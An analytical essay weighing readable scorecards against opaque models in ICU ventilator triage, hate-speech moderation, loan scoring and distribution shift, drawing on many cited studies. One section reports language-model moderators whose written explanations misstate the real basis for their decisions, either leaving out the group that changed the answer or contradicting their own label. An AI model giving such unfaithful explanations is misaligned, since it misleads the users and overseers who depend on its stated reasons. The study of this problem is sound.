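The evidence is mixed on whether Black patients lose out overall. During a COVID-19 surge, staff scored 498 intensive-care patients in case they had to ration care. The share in the lowest priority group was nearly twice as high among Black patients as among others, according to *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*. But in the simulations in *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care*, Black and Hispanic patients got more ventilators than white patients under every plan except a lottery. Both findings are compatible with Miller's. A group can receive a larger share of ventilators because its members are younger or less ill, even if the score exaggerates the risk for many of them.

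The same simulations suggest that, with one ventilator for every two patients, New York's plan would save only about 13 more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery. Survival was 37.6% under New York's plan, 36.3% under a lottery and 39.2% when younger patients went first. The plan's small gain over a lottery comes with a known risk of racial bias.

Plans for rationing ventilators still relied on SOFA almost everywhere in 2026, according to *Simulating crisis triage*. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that the 2025 revision, SOFA-2, predicts deaths among intensive-care patients with an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.77 for the original. Those patients include many at low risk, whereas a rationing committee would have to choose among people who all need life support. The original score's AUROC in that group was only 0.54, so relying on the higher figures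 would be risky.

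## How large the accuracy gap is in content moderation

A breathing rate of 22 adds two points to any patient's score on a triage scorecard, but the same word can be an insult, a quotation or a joke, depending on the words around it and who wrote them. On the hate-speech datasets below, readable models that count words misclassified between 2 and 8 more posts in every 100 than a fine-tuned neural network did. These averages understate the problem, because no list of word weights could classify some of those posts correctly.

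### Two posts and three methods

Suppose a platform bans attacking people for their origin but allows insulting them for their opinions. It should leave up a post that reads "Immigrants are not vermin. Racists are." and take down one that reads "Racists are not vermin. Immigrants are."

The simplest readable method is a word list, which removes both posts if "vermin" is on it and neither if it isn't.

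A linear word-count model learns a weight for each word from posts that reviewers have labelled, then adds up the weights of the words in a new post. It can't distinguish "Immigrants are not vermin. Racists are." from "Racists are not vermin. Immigrants are." because both contain the same words. Suppose the model starts at −1.5, adds 2.0 for "vermin" and 0.8 for "immigrants", and subtracts 0.5 for "racists" and 0.3 for "not". Both posts total 0.5, which converts to a 62% probability of being hateful, and they would tie under any other weights too. Counting pairs of neighbouring words within each sentence doesn't help, since both posts contain "immigrants are", "racists are", "are not" and "not vermin". Three-word phrases would separate them, but most are too rare for a model to learn a reliable weight. Even a single-word model can have tens of thousands of weights, so an overseer can look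 up any word but is unlikely to read the whole list.

A language model can be given the platform's written policy along with the post. It processes the words in order, so it can work out what "Immigrants are" means after "vermin". A current model would probably get both posts right and add a sentence explaining why. Older models were less reliable. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 misjudged 37% of harmless test sentences that negate a hateful statement.

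Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are harder still. Their meaning depends on who is speaking, which may be impossible for any model to tell from the text.

### Gaps measured on the same posts

Two recent studies compared readable and opaque models on the same posts. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, 2025) tested 38 models on several datasets, including a combination of three older collections. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026) used posts from extremist groups and forums. The table shows the percentage of posts that each model classified correctly. The linear models count words but give less weight to those that appear in most posts. RoBERTa is a neural network from 2019, and gpt-oss-20b is an open language model from OpenAI.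 The researchers trained both on labelled posts and gave neither a policy.

| Data | Study | Linear word model | RoBERTa | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three older collections, 48,049 posts | Abusaqer and colleagues | 87.8 | 91.5 | – |
| Gab and Reddit | Nge and colleagues | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | Nge and colleagues | 89.7 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Tweets from extremist groups, implicit hate | Nge and colleagues | 65.5 | 73.8 | 75.7 |
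| Mixture of the last three | Nge and colleagues | 82.1 | 87.2 | 87.9 |

In the first row, the linear model's extra mistakes were almost all missed abuse. Of every 1,000 posts, 579 were labeled hateful. The linear model missed about 83 of these and wrongly flagged 38 other posts. BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa with nearly the same accuracy, missed 44 and wrongly flagged 42. A platform using the linear model would leave more people exposed to abuse but wouldn't silence more speakers.

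However, those labels favour models that count words. About 69% of the posts that Abusaqer and colleagues treated as hateful came from a category that the original annotators had called offensive but not hate speech, so a model could do well by spotting swear words. Real platforms also have a far smaller share of hateful posts. If 1,000 posts in a batch of 100,000 were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, the linear model would catch 856 of them and wrongly flag about 9,000 other posts. BERT would catch 924 and wrongly flag about 9,900. Neither model would be fit to remove posts without further checks.

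On Stormfront, the two models differ much more in the share of hateful sentences they catch than in accuracy. Hateful sentences make up 11% of the data, so a model that flagged nothing would be 89% accurate. The other scores that Nge and colleagues report imply that the linear model caught roughly a tenth of the hateful sentences and RoBERTa about 60%. Much of that difference comes from where each model's threshold fell, since their AUROCs were fairly close, at 0.819 and 0.846. On the mixed data, the AUROC gap was 0.063, about the same as eCART's lead over NEWS2 on hospital wards.

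Even the opaque models did poorly on implicit hate, which avoids slurs and open threats, though the gap looks widest there. About 24% of the tweets tested were labeled implicit hate. If the rest were harmless, a model that flagged nothing would have been 76% accurate, slightly above gpt-oss-20b. The AUROC for gpt-oss-20b was 0.518, barely better than chance.

Nge and colleagues also report that adding reworded copies of the training posts raised the linear model's accuracy on Stormfront to 98.2%, higher than any accuracy in the table. That would reverse the gap, but the result needs replicating. A gain of more than eight points from rewording is surprising, and it could arise if copies of the same sentence ended up in both the training and test data.

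Neither study tested a plain word list or a current language model working from a written policy. The best recent figures for such language models come from HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short sentences that researchers wrote to test particular skills, such as recognising a quotation. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current Chinese models on it. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences classified correctly, was between 0.953 and 0.966. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences (16%) that quote hate speech to challenge it. The three older models in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* got 77% to 94% of such sentences wrong. The prompts differed, but that is unlikely to explain so large an improvement. Real posts are messier than HateCheck's sentences,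 so the models would probably do worse on them.

### Which groups the errors fall on

HateCheck repeats many of its sentences for seven groups, changing only the group's name, which makes unequal treatment easy to measure. Wang and Song found that Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but classified the same sentence about women as personal dislike.

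The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The differences fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Hy4 also missed more hate against immigrants than before, on the grounds that the definition doesn't list immigration status. A clearer policy can therefore introduce a new error without fixing the one it was meant to fix.

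Wrongful removals affect other people. Wang and Song cite earlier research in which deployed classifiers flagged African American English too often. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models on reclaimed slurs, using 100 posts for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement between models and annotators ranged from slightly below chance to weak, and was worst for the n-word, where almost every model did worse than chance.

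About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after the researchers supplied definitions. WildGuard, a neural network built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed post, just as a word list would have. A platform that replaces an inspectable model with a neural network may therefore still get one that ignores context.

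Chance and Chang tested models that are now old. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because the annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt didn't include that context. A platform often knows more about the author than is in the text, and giving the model some of that information might help more than a better definition would.

### AutoModerator

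Reddit's volunteer moderators have for years used AutoModerator, an inspectable system that applies rules written by each community's moderators. A rule might hold back any comment that contains a listed word and comes from an account less than a week old. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others about AutoModerator.

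According to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), the automoderator saves moderators time and can spare them the strain of reading disturbing posts. They can also adapt it to their own community, so a word banned in one can be normal in another.

AutoModerator fails in the way we would expect from the two invented posts. Input's *AutoMod could help human moderators clean up sites like Reddit* describes how it can't take account of context, so it often deletes posts it shouldn't, and users then have to ask a person to look again. Moderators could read every line of their own rules but still had trouble predicting what the rules would do, so they needed to test them on real posts. *The Case of Reddit Automoderator* (Venkatagiri, 2020) notes that Jhaver and colleagues found a need for audit tools to help tune the rules.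 *ModSandbox* (2022) reports that moderators corrected mistakes by hand or changed a rule after it had gone wrong, and proposes a tool that finds likely errors before a rule takes effect.

Moderators normally keep their AutoModerator rules private, partly because people could otherwise evade a word list by changing their spelling. A user whose comment disappears therefore can't see the rule that removed it, even though the rule is simple.

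### A readable policy with an unreadable model

Language models that read a written policy are easier to inspect than a fully opaque classifier but harder to inspect than a word list. The best-known open example is gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer supplies the policy at the time of use, and the model reads it together with the post, writes out some reasoning and returns a label (OpenAI, 2025, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*).

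A model that takes its policy from the prompt has advantages over a classifier whose criteria are fixed in training. A platform can publish the policy, a user can point to the clause that protects her post, and a moderator can change a sentence without retraining the model. Chance and Chang could influence only these prompted models, because WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 had no instruction they could change.

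But gpt-oss-safeguard is still opaque through complexity, because it uses billions of numerical weights to get from the readable policy to a label. When Chance and Chang gave a similar model, ShieldGemma, a sentence saying that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The sentence made the model more lenient in general and did little to help it tell the two apart.

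OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts, and GPT-5 Thinking, a much bigger general model, for 43.2%. The test is strict, since a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies would also score about 46% if its errors were independent. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy alone.

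Reasoning models are also too slow and expensive to run on every post. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its own comparable system should examine. A post that those classifiers pass over is never compared with the policy, so the published text describes only part of the process.

Small communities might gain the most. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) tested six open language models on more than 50,000 posts from hundreds of Mastodon servers, each with its own public rules. People who reviewed the results found the models' judgements close to their own, though some wanted them to recognise heavy sarcasm better.

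### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

If a linear model removes a post because the word "vermin" adds 2.0 to its score, the user learns exactly what happened and has good grounds to complain. A language model's reason will sound much better, but it is only more text from the same network. OpenAI warns that its models' written reasoning can include invented content and misstate the policy. OpenAI avoided training the models directly on that reasoning, which may help keep it informative but also has drawbacks.

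HateCheck's matched sentences, which differ only in the group they name, can test whether a model applies its stated reasons consistently. GLM-5.3-Flash classified "So sick of being around women like you" as personal frustration with an individual, and so not hate speech. When "trans people" replaced "women", it labelled the sentence hostility towards a protected group. The first reason applies equally to both sentences, so something about the group changed the answer, and the explanation left it out. Wang and Song found the same pattern in 22 of the 30 sentences about women that Hy4 missed. They treat these explanations as the model's stated rules and make no claim about its internal workings.

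Chance and Chang similarly found that adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models began to use the definitions' vocabulary in their reasons whichever way they decided. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the new prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

Other failures are easier to spot, as in *SMARTER* (2025), where a model generates an argument that a post meets the definition of hate speech and then labels it "Normal". In *Explain the Flag* (2026), reviewers gave explanations of wrong decisions lower marks for content, and some explanations exaggerated how toxic a post was. The text could still be fluent, so users can't treat good prose as a sign that the decision was right.

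Deployers can partly measure how good a model's explanations are. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores them on whether the words they quote support the decision, whether they identify the targeted group and whether their parts are consistent, among other things. A platform can also edit the feature that an explanation cites and run the post again, as a lender can rerun a loan application without the late payment cited for a rejection. If the label doesn't change, the explanation was at best incomplete.

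### Equally accurate models that disagree

Equally accurate moderation models can disagree about individual cases, like the equally good trees for the COMPAS data. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some starting weights and the order of the training posts. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model. For 34% of the test posts, at least two of the 35 gave opposite answers. For a second classifier, the figure was 24%.

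The researchers compare this to judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases, but that overstates the disagreement. Any two of the 35 models disagreed on only 8.3% of posts, and a typical disputed post split them about 86% to 14%. The 34% would also grow if the researchers trained more models, since each new one could be the first to dissent on a post. The 8.3% is more informative for a user because it is roughly the chance that another equally good model would have decided her case differently.

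That is still a lot of people on a large platform, and the conflicts affect some groups more than others. With the first classifier, they affected about 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people and 30% of those attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues also found conflicts on posts where every human annotator had agreed, so ambiguous language can't be the whole explanation.

A linear model avoids this problem because the usual training method has a single best answer, so training it twice on the same posts gives the same weights. The platform could still have picked different words or a different model of equal accuracy. Policy-reading models have a version of the problem too. Chance and Chang cite research in which changing a prompt's capitalisation or punctuation altered performance.

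### Accuracy or decisions that users can contest

The legal scholar Tao Huang argues that accuracy should not be the main standard for language models in moderation. He wants decisions in easy cases to be accurate, fast and transparent, but he thinks users need a reasoned justification and a way to take part in hard cases, where reasonable people disagree. He thinks language models are most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, drafting explanations, gathering context for human reviewers and helping users present their arguments.

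The reclaimed slurs support Huang on one point, since a platform that chose different annotators would get a different accuracy score. But a good explanation doesn't help someone who reads abuse the model missed. Language models can also write a convincing justification for either decision. Huang's standard therefore depends on people being able to appeal to someone who can overrule the model.

The EU's Digital Services Act provides for such appeals. It requires platforms to give users specific reasons for a restriction and to say whether they used automation. Users can complain to the platform, which must not decide the complaint using software alone, and can then go to an independent dispute body.

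The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Automattic's *Report Appeals* gives a reversal rate of 43% for Tumblr, or 52% without duplicate appeals. These rates show that users can get many decisions reversed without being able to inspect the model, but they aren't error rates for moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong.

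Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the independent bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. When its staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. On hate speech, they overturned 35 of 77 removals (45%) and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up (70%). These are only cases that somebody chose to dispute, and the figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones. Still, they suggest that missed abuse, the linear models' main weakness, deserves as much attention as wrongful removal.

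The process is slow, averaging 65 days, and platforms don't have to follow the result. In 72% of its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Most of those users were trying to recover a suspended account, and no independent reviewer saw the post that led to the suspension.

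## Whether reading a model exposes its faults, and whether accuracy lasts

Reddit's moderators had trouble predicting what their own readable rules would do. This is a problem for supporters of inspectable models, who assume that people who can read a model will notice when it is wrong. Supporters of the most accurate model assume that its lead on past cases will carry over to new ones. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and the results depend heavily on who is reading the model and how the new cases differ from the old.

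### Pricing flats with a clear model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 American crowdworkers. Participants estimated the sale prices of flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, and only the display of the model varied. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. In most of the experiments, the model used either two inputs or eight.

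In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model showed that they understood it by guessing its predictions better than the others did, by about 0.9 standard deviations. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the hidden eight-input model followed theirs. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prices instead of adjusting them.

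The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants should have lowered the price, but they did so less when they could see the model's weights. The table shows the difference in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

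| Experiment | People recruited | What was different | Shortfall in correction with a clear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to American averages | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People wrote down their own price before seeing the model | 0.01 |
| 4, without a warning | about 400 | Two-input model only | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | about 400 | A message said that the flat was unusual | 0.00 |

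These effects are modest, but they are the opposite of what most people would expect. For the effect of 0.37, someone with the hidden model would correct the price more than someone with the clear model about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd layout because they were busy with the model's weights. In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's price before giving their own, and those who could calculate it may have fixed on a figure that was too high. The third and fourth experiments fit this account, because the shortfall disappeared when people priced the flat before seeing the model or read a warning about the flat. For an even stranger flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning only halved the shortfall, to 0.17, though the remainder could be due to chance.

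Seeing the model's weights hindered participants who were trying to price a flat, but they were laypeople who earned at most $2.50, and a loan officer who uses one scorecard every day might do better. The weights did help the researchers, who easily saw that the model valued bathrooms too highly when everything else stayed the same, and designed the unusual flats to exploit this. They say that finding such a fault in an opaque model would have been harder.

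### What experts find before launch

A developer or doctor who reviews an additive model before launch has time to study whole curves. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program built for this purpose. Experts can redraw a model's curves on screen and see how each change affects accuracy, overall and for particular groups of patients. Caruana, who worked on the asthma fault in the pneumonia project, helped develop the program.

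A doctor on the team used the program on a model that predicted which children at a large hospital should receive treatment for sepsis. The team had data on 26,564 patients, and the model's AUROC was 0.865. The temperature curve had roughly the right shape, with higher risk for both fever and abnormally low temperatures. But it also had a peak at about 96°F (35.6°C), where the model rated children as sicker than at 95°F, and the doctor knew of no physiological reason for the difference. The curve dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had treated those children's fevers and waited to see whether the treatment worked. The model would therefore rate a child in the dip as safer than one with a slightly lower fever. The doctor removed the peak, flattened the dip and smoothed out several smaller dips at higher temperatures.

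This example shows that a slow reading can find kinks that test results alone would probably not have revealed. But it wasn't a controlled experiment with faults planted in the model, so we can't tell how many the doctor missed. There is also no evidence yet that children fare better with the edited model.

An expert can also explain away a strange pattern. The model put the lowest sepsis risk at about five breaths a minute below the normal rate for a child's age. The team accepted this, reasoning that healthy people breathe more slowly than the official range suggests. They may well be right, but plausible explanations can be wrong, as the surgeons who believed in radical mastectomy found out.

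Experts also have to read the curves correctly. In Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, doctors judged whether statements about a model's risk curves were true. They were right 83% of the time, and their median confidence rating was "certain". Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret such models, though doctors had more trouble with more complex curves. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, study the number of peaks and troughs in a curve, which is one likely source of difficulty.

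An error rate of one in six is acceptable for a team that can discuss each graph, but it would be worrying for a doctor reading alone in a hurry. Readers can also misread the scale, because many of these curves show log odds, where one extra point raises a 1% risk to 2.7% but a 50% risk to 73%.

Some faults are visible only when many cases are viewed together. Suppose a bank's clerks enter an income of 0 whenever they don't know it. One applicant with no income looks normal, but a graph of 1,000 applicants has an obvious spike at zero. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) examined a similar fault, in which developers had handled missing values badly. The researchers trained a program to detect the fault from an additive model's curves or from SHAP explanations. It succeeded with either, but was less accurate when it saw ten cases or fewer. Crowdworkers who saw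 1,000 cases at once in scatter plots had results that broadly matched the program's.

A loan officer who sees one applicant at a time therefore lacks the information to find such a fault, whatever model she uses. The experiment also offers only limited support for inspectable models, because SHAP, which works on opaque models, revealed the fault too.

### Explanations of opaque models

The evidence on explanations is worse for users who see one case at a time. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

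They then saw six cases with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a normal model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. These were the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

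The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations recovered about 2.3 of those points. The 95% interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations may help somewhat or not at all. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done better without the model.

A developer checking an opaque model before launch has more time but faces a different problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks on images with planted false clues. In one dataset, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who hadn't reached puberty, so that a network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They counted a network as faulty if adding the clue to other images changed its answer to the matching category more than 85% of the time.

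Heat maps could reveal the problem if the researchers already suspected the tag and gave the faulty network an X-ray that had one. They worked less well when the clue was a blurred background. The harder test used ordinary X-rays without the clue, as a developer who had never thought of tags might. In that test, none of the three kinds of explanation reliably distinguished faulty networks from sound ones. Heat maps also wrongly suggested that sound networks relied on a clue.

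Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped people who got no hint about false clues. Among those who did get a hint, only a method that tests for a named concept helped, and only when the clues were visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations expose unknown false clues, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some methods may be effective. That would be useful to developers, but people can miss the necessary information even when an explanation contains it.

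This suggests that additive models have an advantage in a review before launch. The doctor examining the sepsis model didn't have to suspect a problem at 96°F, because the program drew the whole temperature curve. A developer using heat maps has to think of the hospital tag and find an image that includes it. But the advantage covers only the model's inputs, so the doctor couldn't have learned from the curves about a symptom that the hospital never recorded.

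More recent evidence mostly agrees with Jabbour's trial. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with heat maps as well. The gain from adding heat maps was about seven more correct readings out of 875, which could easily be chance.

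*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the ratings that a group of language models gave to teaching videos, then asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts gave a planted error less support than a correct rating 77% of the time, so they were fairly good at spotting mistakes. But they rarely changed their own ratings. An organisation that relies on staff to overrule a faulty model therefore has to check that they act on their doubts.

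Neither study gave people an inspectable model, so they don't confirm the surprising result about flats. They do strengthen the case against relying on explanations to protect people from an opaque model's mistakes. A deployer that wants to benefit from a readable model should have experts review it on many cases before launch, and shouldn't expect the person handling each case to catch what the experts missed.

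### Why a small lead may not last

The statistician David Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argues that much of the advantage of complex models disappears outside the laboratory. He begins with diminishing returns. Suppose that every input has a correlation of τ with the outcome and of ρ with every other input. The share of the variation in the outcome that *d* inputs explain is then

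*d*τ² / (1 + (*d* − 1)ρ).

If each input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other input, the first explains 25% of the variation in the outcome. The second adds 8 percentage points, the third 4 and the tenth less than half a point, because each new input mostly repeats information from the earlier ones. Hand thinks the gains from making a model more complex shrink in a similar way, with simple rules capturing the large differences between groups and complex ones adding finer details.

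On ten randomly chosen datasets, a simple linear rule from the 1930s achieved between 85% and 100% of the best published method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. But the statistician Jerome Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, points out that the linear rule made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of the datasets. On one of them, it achieved 91% of that improvement but misclassified 83 cases in every 1,000, compared with 14 for the best method. Friedman adds that if a machine misreads twice as many postcodes, the post office pays twice as much to redirect the mail. For decisions about people, comparing the number of errors is surely right, since each error harms someone.

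Hand's more important argument is that the future differs from the training data. He had records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear rule and a decision tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers, then tested both on later ones. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer.

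The bank had to wait two years to find out which borrowers would repay. By the time it knew the outcomes for the first 5,000 customers and could build a model, roughly the 40,000th customer was applying. The tree's lead was therefore fading when the bank could first have used the tree.

Errors in the recorded outcomes can also matter more than the choice of model. Hand considers what happens if a fraction δ of the cases in each class carries the wrong label. A true risk of *p* then appears in the data as

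(1 − δ)*p* + δ(1 − *p*).

If 5% of labels are wrong, a true risk of 2% looks like 6.8%, and a true risk of 5.6% looks like 10%. A lender that refuses everyone above 10% would turn away many applicants whose true risk is well below that limit, whether it used a scorecard or a hundred decision trees. Hand adds that such errors favour simpler models, much as random noise does in Semenova and colleagues' argument.

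The definition of the outcome may change too. Lenders often consider a borrower in default after three months of missed payments, but in a different economy they might prefer four. A model that fits the three-month definition very closely may have learned details that don't apply to the new one.

These arguments show that changes in the world can affect accuracy by more than the gap between two models, but not that the gap closes. If a recession lowers both models' accuracy by ten points, the one that was two points better may still be two points better. Hand's argument therefore also depends on complex models losing more accuracy than simple ones. He thinks they will, because broad patterns are more likely to persist than details.

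Friedman sees no reason in principle to expect a traditional simple model to cope better with a changing population than a cautious version of a complex one. Most modern methods let analysts control how closely the model fits the training data, so an analyst who expects change can choose a looser fit. Friedman accepts, however, that ordinary tests on held-out data will encourage analysts to fit too closely when the population is changing.

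Stine, in *Comment*, largely agrees with Hand but had expected many examples of complex models failing. The loan example uses a single dataset, and its "complex" model is one decision tree, which people can often read, so it provides little evidence about boosted trees or neural networks. Robert Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, adds that analysts can compare models across a range of possible costs and class proportions, so a small lead may still be meaningful when those are uncertain. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, accepts that statisticians have tools for these problems and for changing populations, but asks how often anyone builds them into a working model.

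### Whether simple models hold up better

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, ran a much larger test of distribution shift. They trained 19 kinds of model on 15 tasks and tested each model on both familiar and unfamiliar groups. For example, they trained a model to predict hospital readmission on patients who had arrived by some routes, and tested it on patients who had arrived by another. These are some of the losses in accuracy for the best boosted trees:

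| Task | What differed between training and test | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity loans | Outside estimate of the borrower's risk | 22.6 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Readmission within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Income above $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

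The median loss across all 15 tasks was 5.1 points, as much as the EBM's widest gap in Eisenberg and colleagues' tests. Hand is therefore right that a change in population can matter more than the choice of model. But Gardner and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which boosted trees lost accuracy, so we can't infer how often this happens to lenders or hospitals.

Across all models and tasks, accuracy on familiar groups had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Gardner and colleagues conclude that improving a model on familiar data will probably improve it elsewhere too. This supports choosing the more accurate model, but less strongly than the correlation suggests, because an easy task is likely to be easy for every model in both settings. That would produce a high correlation even if the models' ranking within each task changed between the two settings. A bank choosing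 between two models for one task needs to know whether their ranking holds on unfamiliar groups.

No method consistently beat boosted trees on unfamiliar groups, including several designed to withstand such changes. Those methods tended to narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar groups by doing worse on the familiar ones. Similarly, a simple model that "degrades less" may still be less accurate on unfamiliar groups. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 78% makes more mistakes on them than one that falls from 86% to 81%.

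The 19 methods included no linear or additive models, so the benchmark can't show whether inspectable models lose less accuracy when the data shift. Billa and colleagues compared only inspectable models, so their results can't show this either. They created artificial shifts by changing the share of positive cases in the test data, up to double the usual level. For tasks with a numerical outcome, they left a quarter of the outcome range out of training and tested the models on it.

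With numerical outcomes, the EBM stayed among the best methods after the shift, along with two other fairly flexible ones. Ordinary decision trees fell in the ranking even though they are easier to read, and so did a regression with many combined terms. Some plain linear models held up relatively well. With yes-or-no outcomes, which are more relevant to loans and triage, the methods still had no clear order after the shift. The short trees didn't gain ground on the EBM when the outcomes changed, which suggests that simplicity alone doesn't protect a model.

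This evidence doesn't show that inspectable models generally degrade less. Hand's loan data show that they can, and Friedman's reply explains why they needn't. The evidence also doesn't show that a more accurate model usually keeps a small lead.

Sometimes an opaque model's apparent lead in accuracy isn't real. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) examined American health surveys widely used to predict heart disease. Two of the inputs reflected things that happen after a diagnosis, as antibiotic orders did in Epic's first sepsis model, and they accounted for the high accuracy reported in earlier papers. Without them, an inspectable model did as well as boosted trees and tabular foundation models.

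Decision thresholds also carried over between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but one year is a weaker test than the nearly five years in Hand's loan data. A lender could run a harder test on its own records by training both models on old loans and comparing them on the most recent loans with known outcomes.

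## What organisations have given up for inspectability

In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a credit score that consumers can add up themselves, and it says it gave up a gain in accuracy to do so. Amsterdam chose a readable model to select welfare applications for investigation and cancelled it after a pilot. A hospital in North Carolina instead kept a neural network and assigned nurses to check its alerts.

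### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

In 2024, SCHUFA was calculating well over 50 scores, according to heise's *NextGen Scoring*, which covers a presentation the bureau gave that year. Six were for whole industries, such as banking, and others were for particular transactions or individual clients. Consumers who asked for their score got a separate "basic score", which SCHUFA derived from the industry scores and says it never passed on to companies. An applicant could therefore check her score without seeing the one her bank used.

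SCHUFA's scores were logistic regressions, and it had begun to show business customers the complete algorithm if they signed a confidentiality agreement. But publishing the weights wouldn't have made the scores easy to use. If someone applied for a credit card from a new bank, six inputs were involved, including how many cards she had, how old the oldest was and how many bank contracts SCHUFA had on file. Some of these might raise her score while others lowered it. SCHUFA's online simulator could only show that the effect depended on the individual case.

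The designers of the new score wanted a card application to affect two or three inputs at most. They also preferred inputs for which risk rises steadily, a pattern that some lenders enforce in boosted trees with monotonicity constraints. For example, almost 90% of consumers had taken out no new loans in the previous year and were a below-average risk, and the risk rose with each new loan. The designers dropped the number of credit cards, which helped to predict default, because it was harder to explain.

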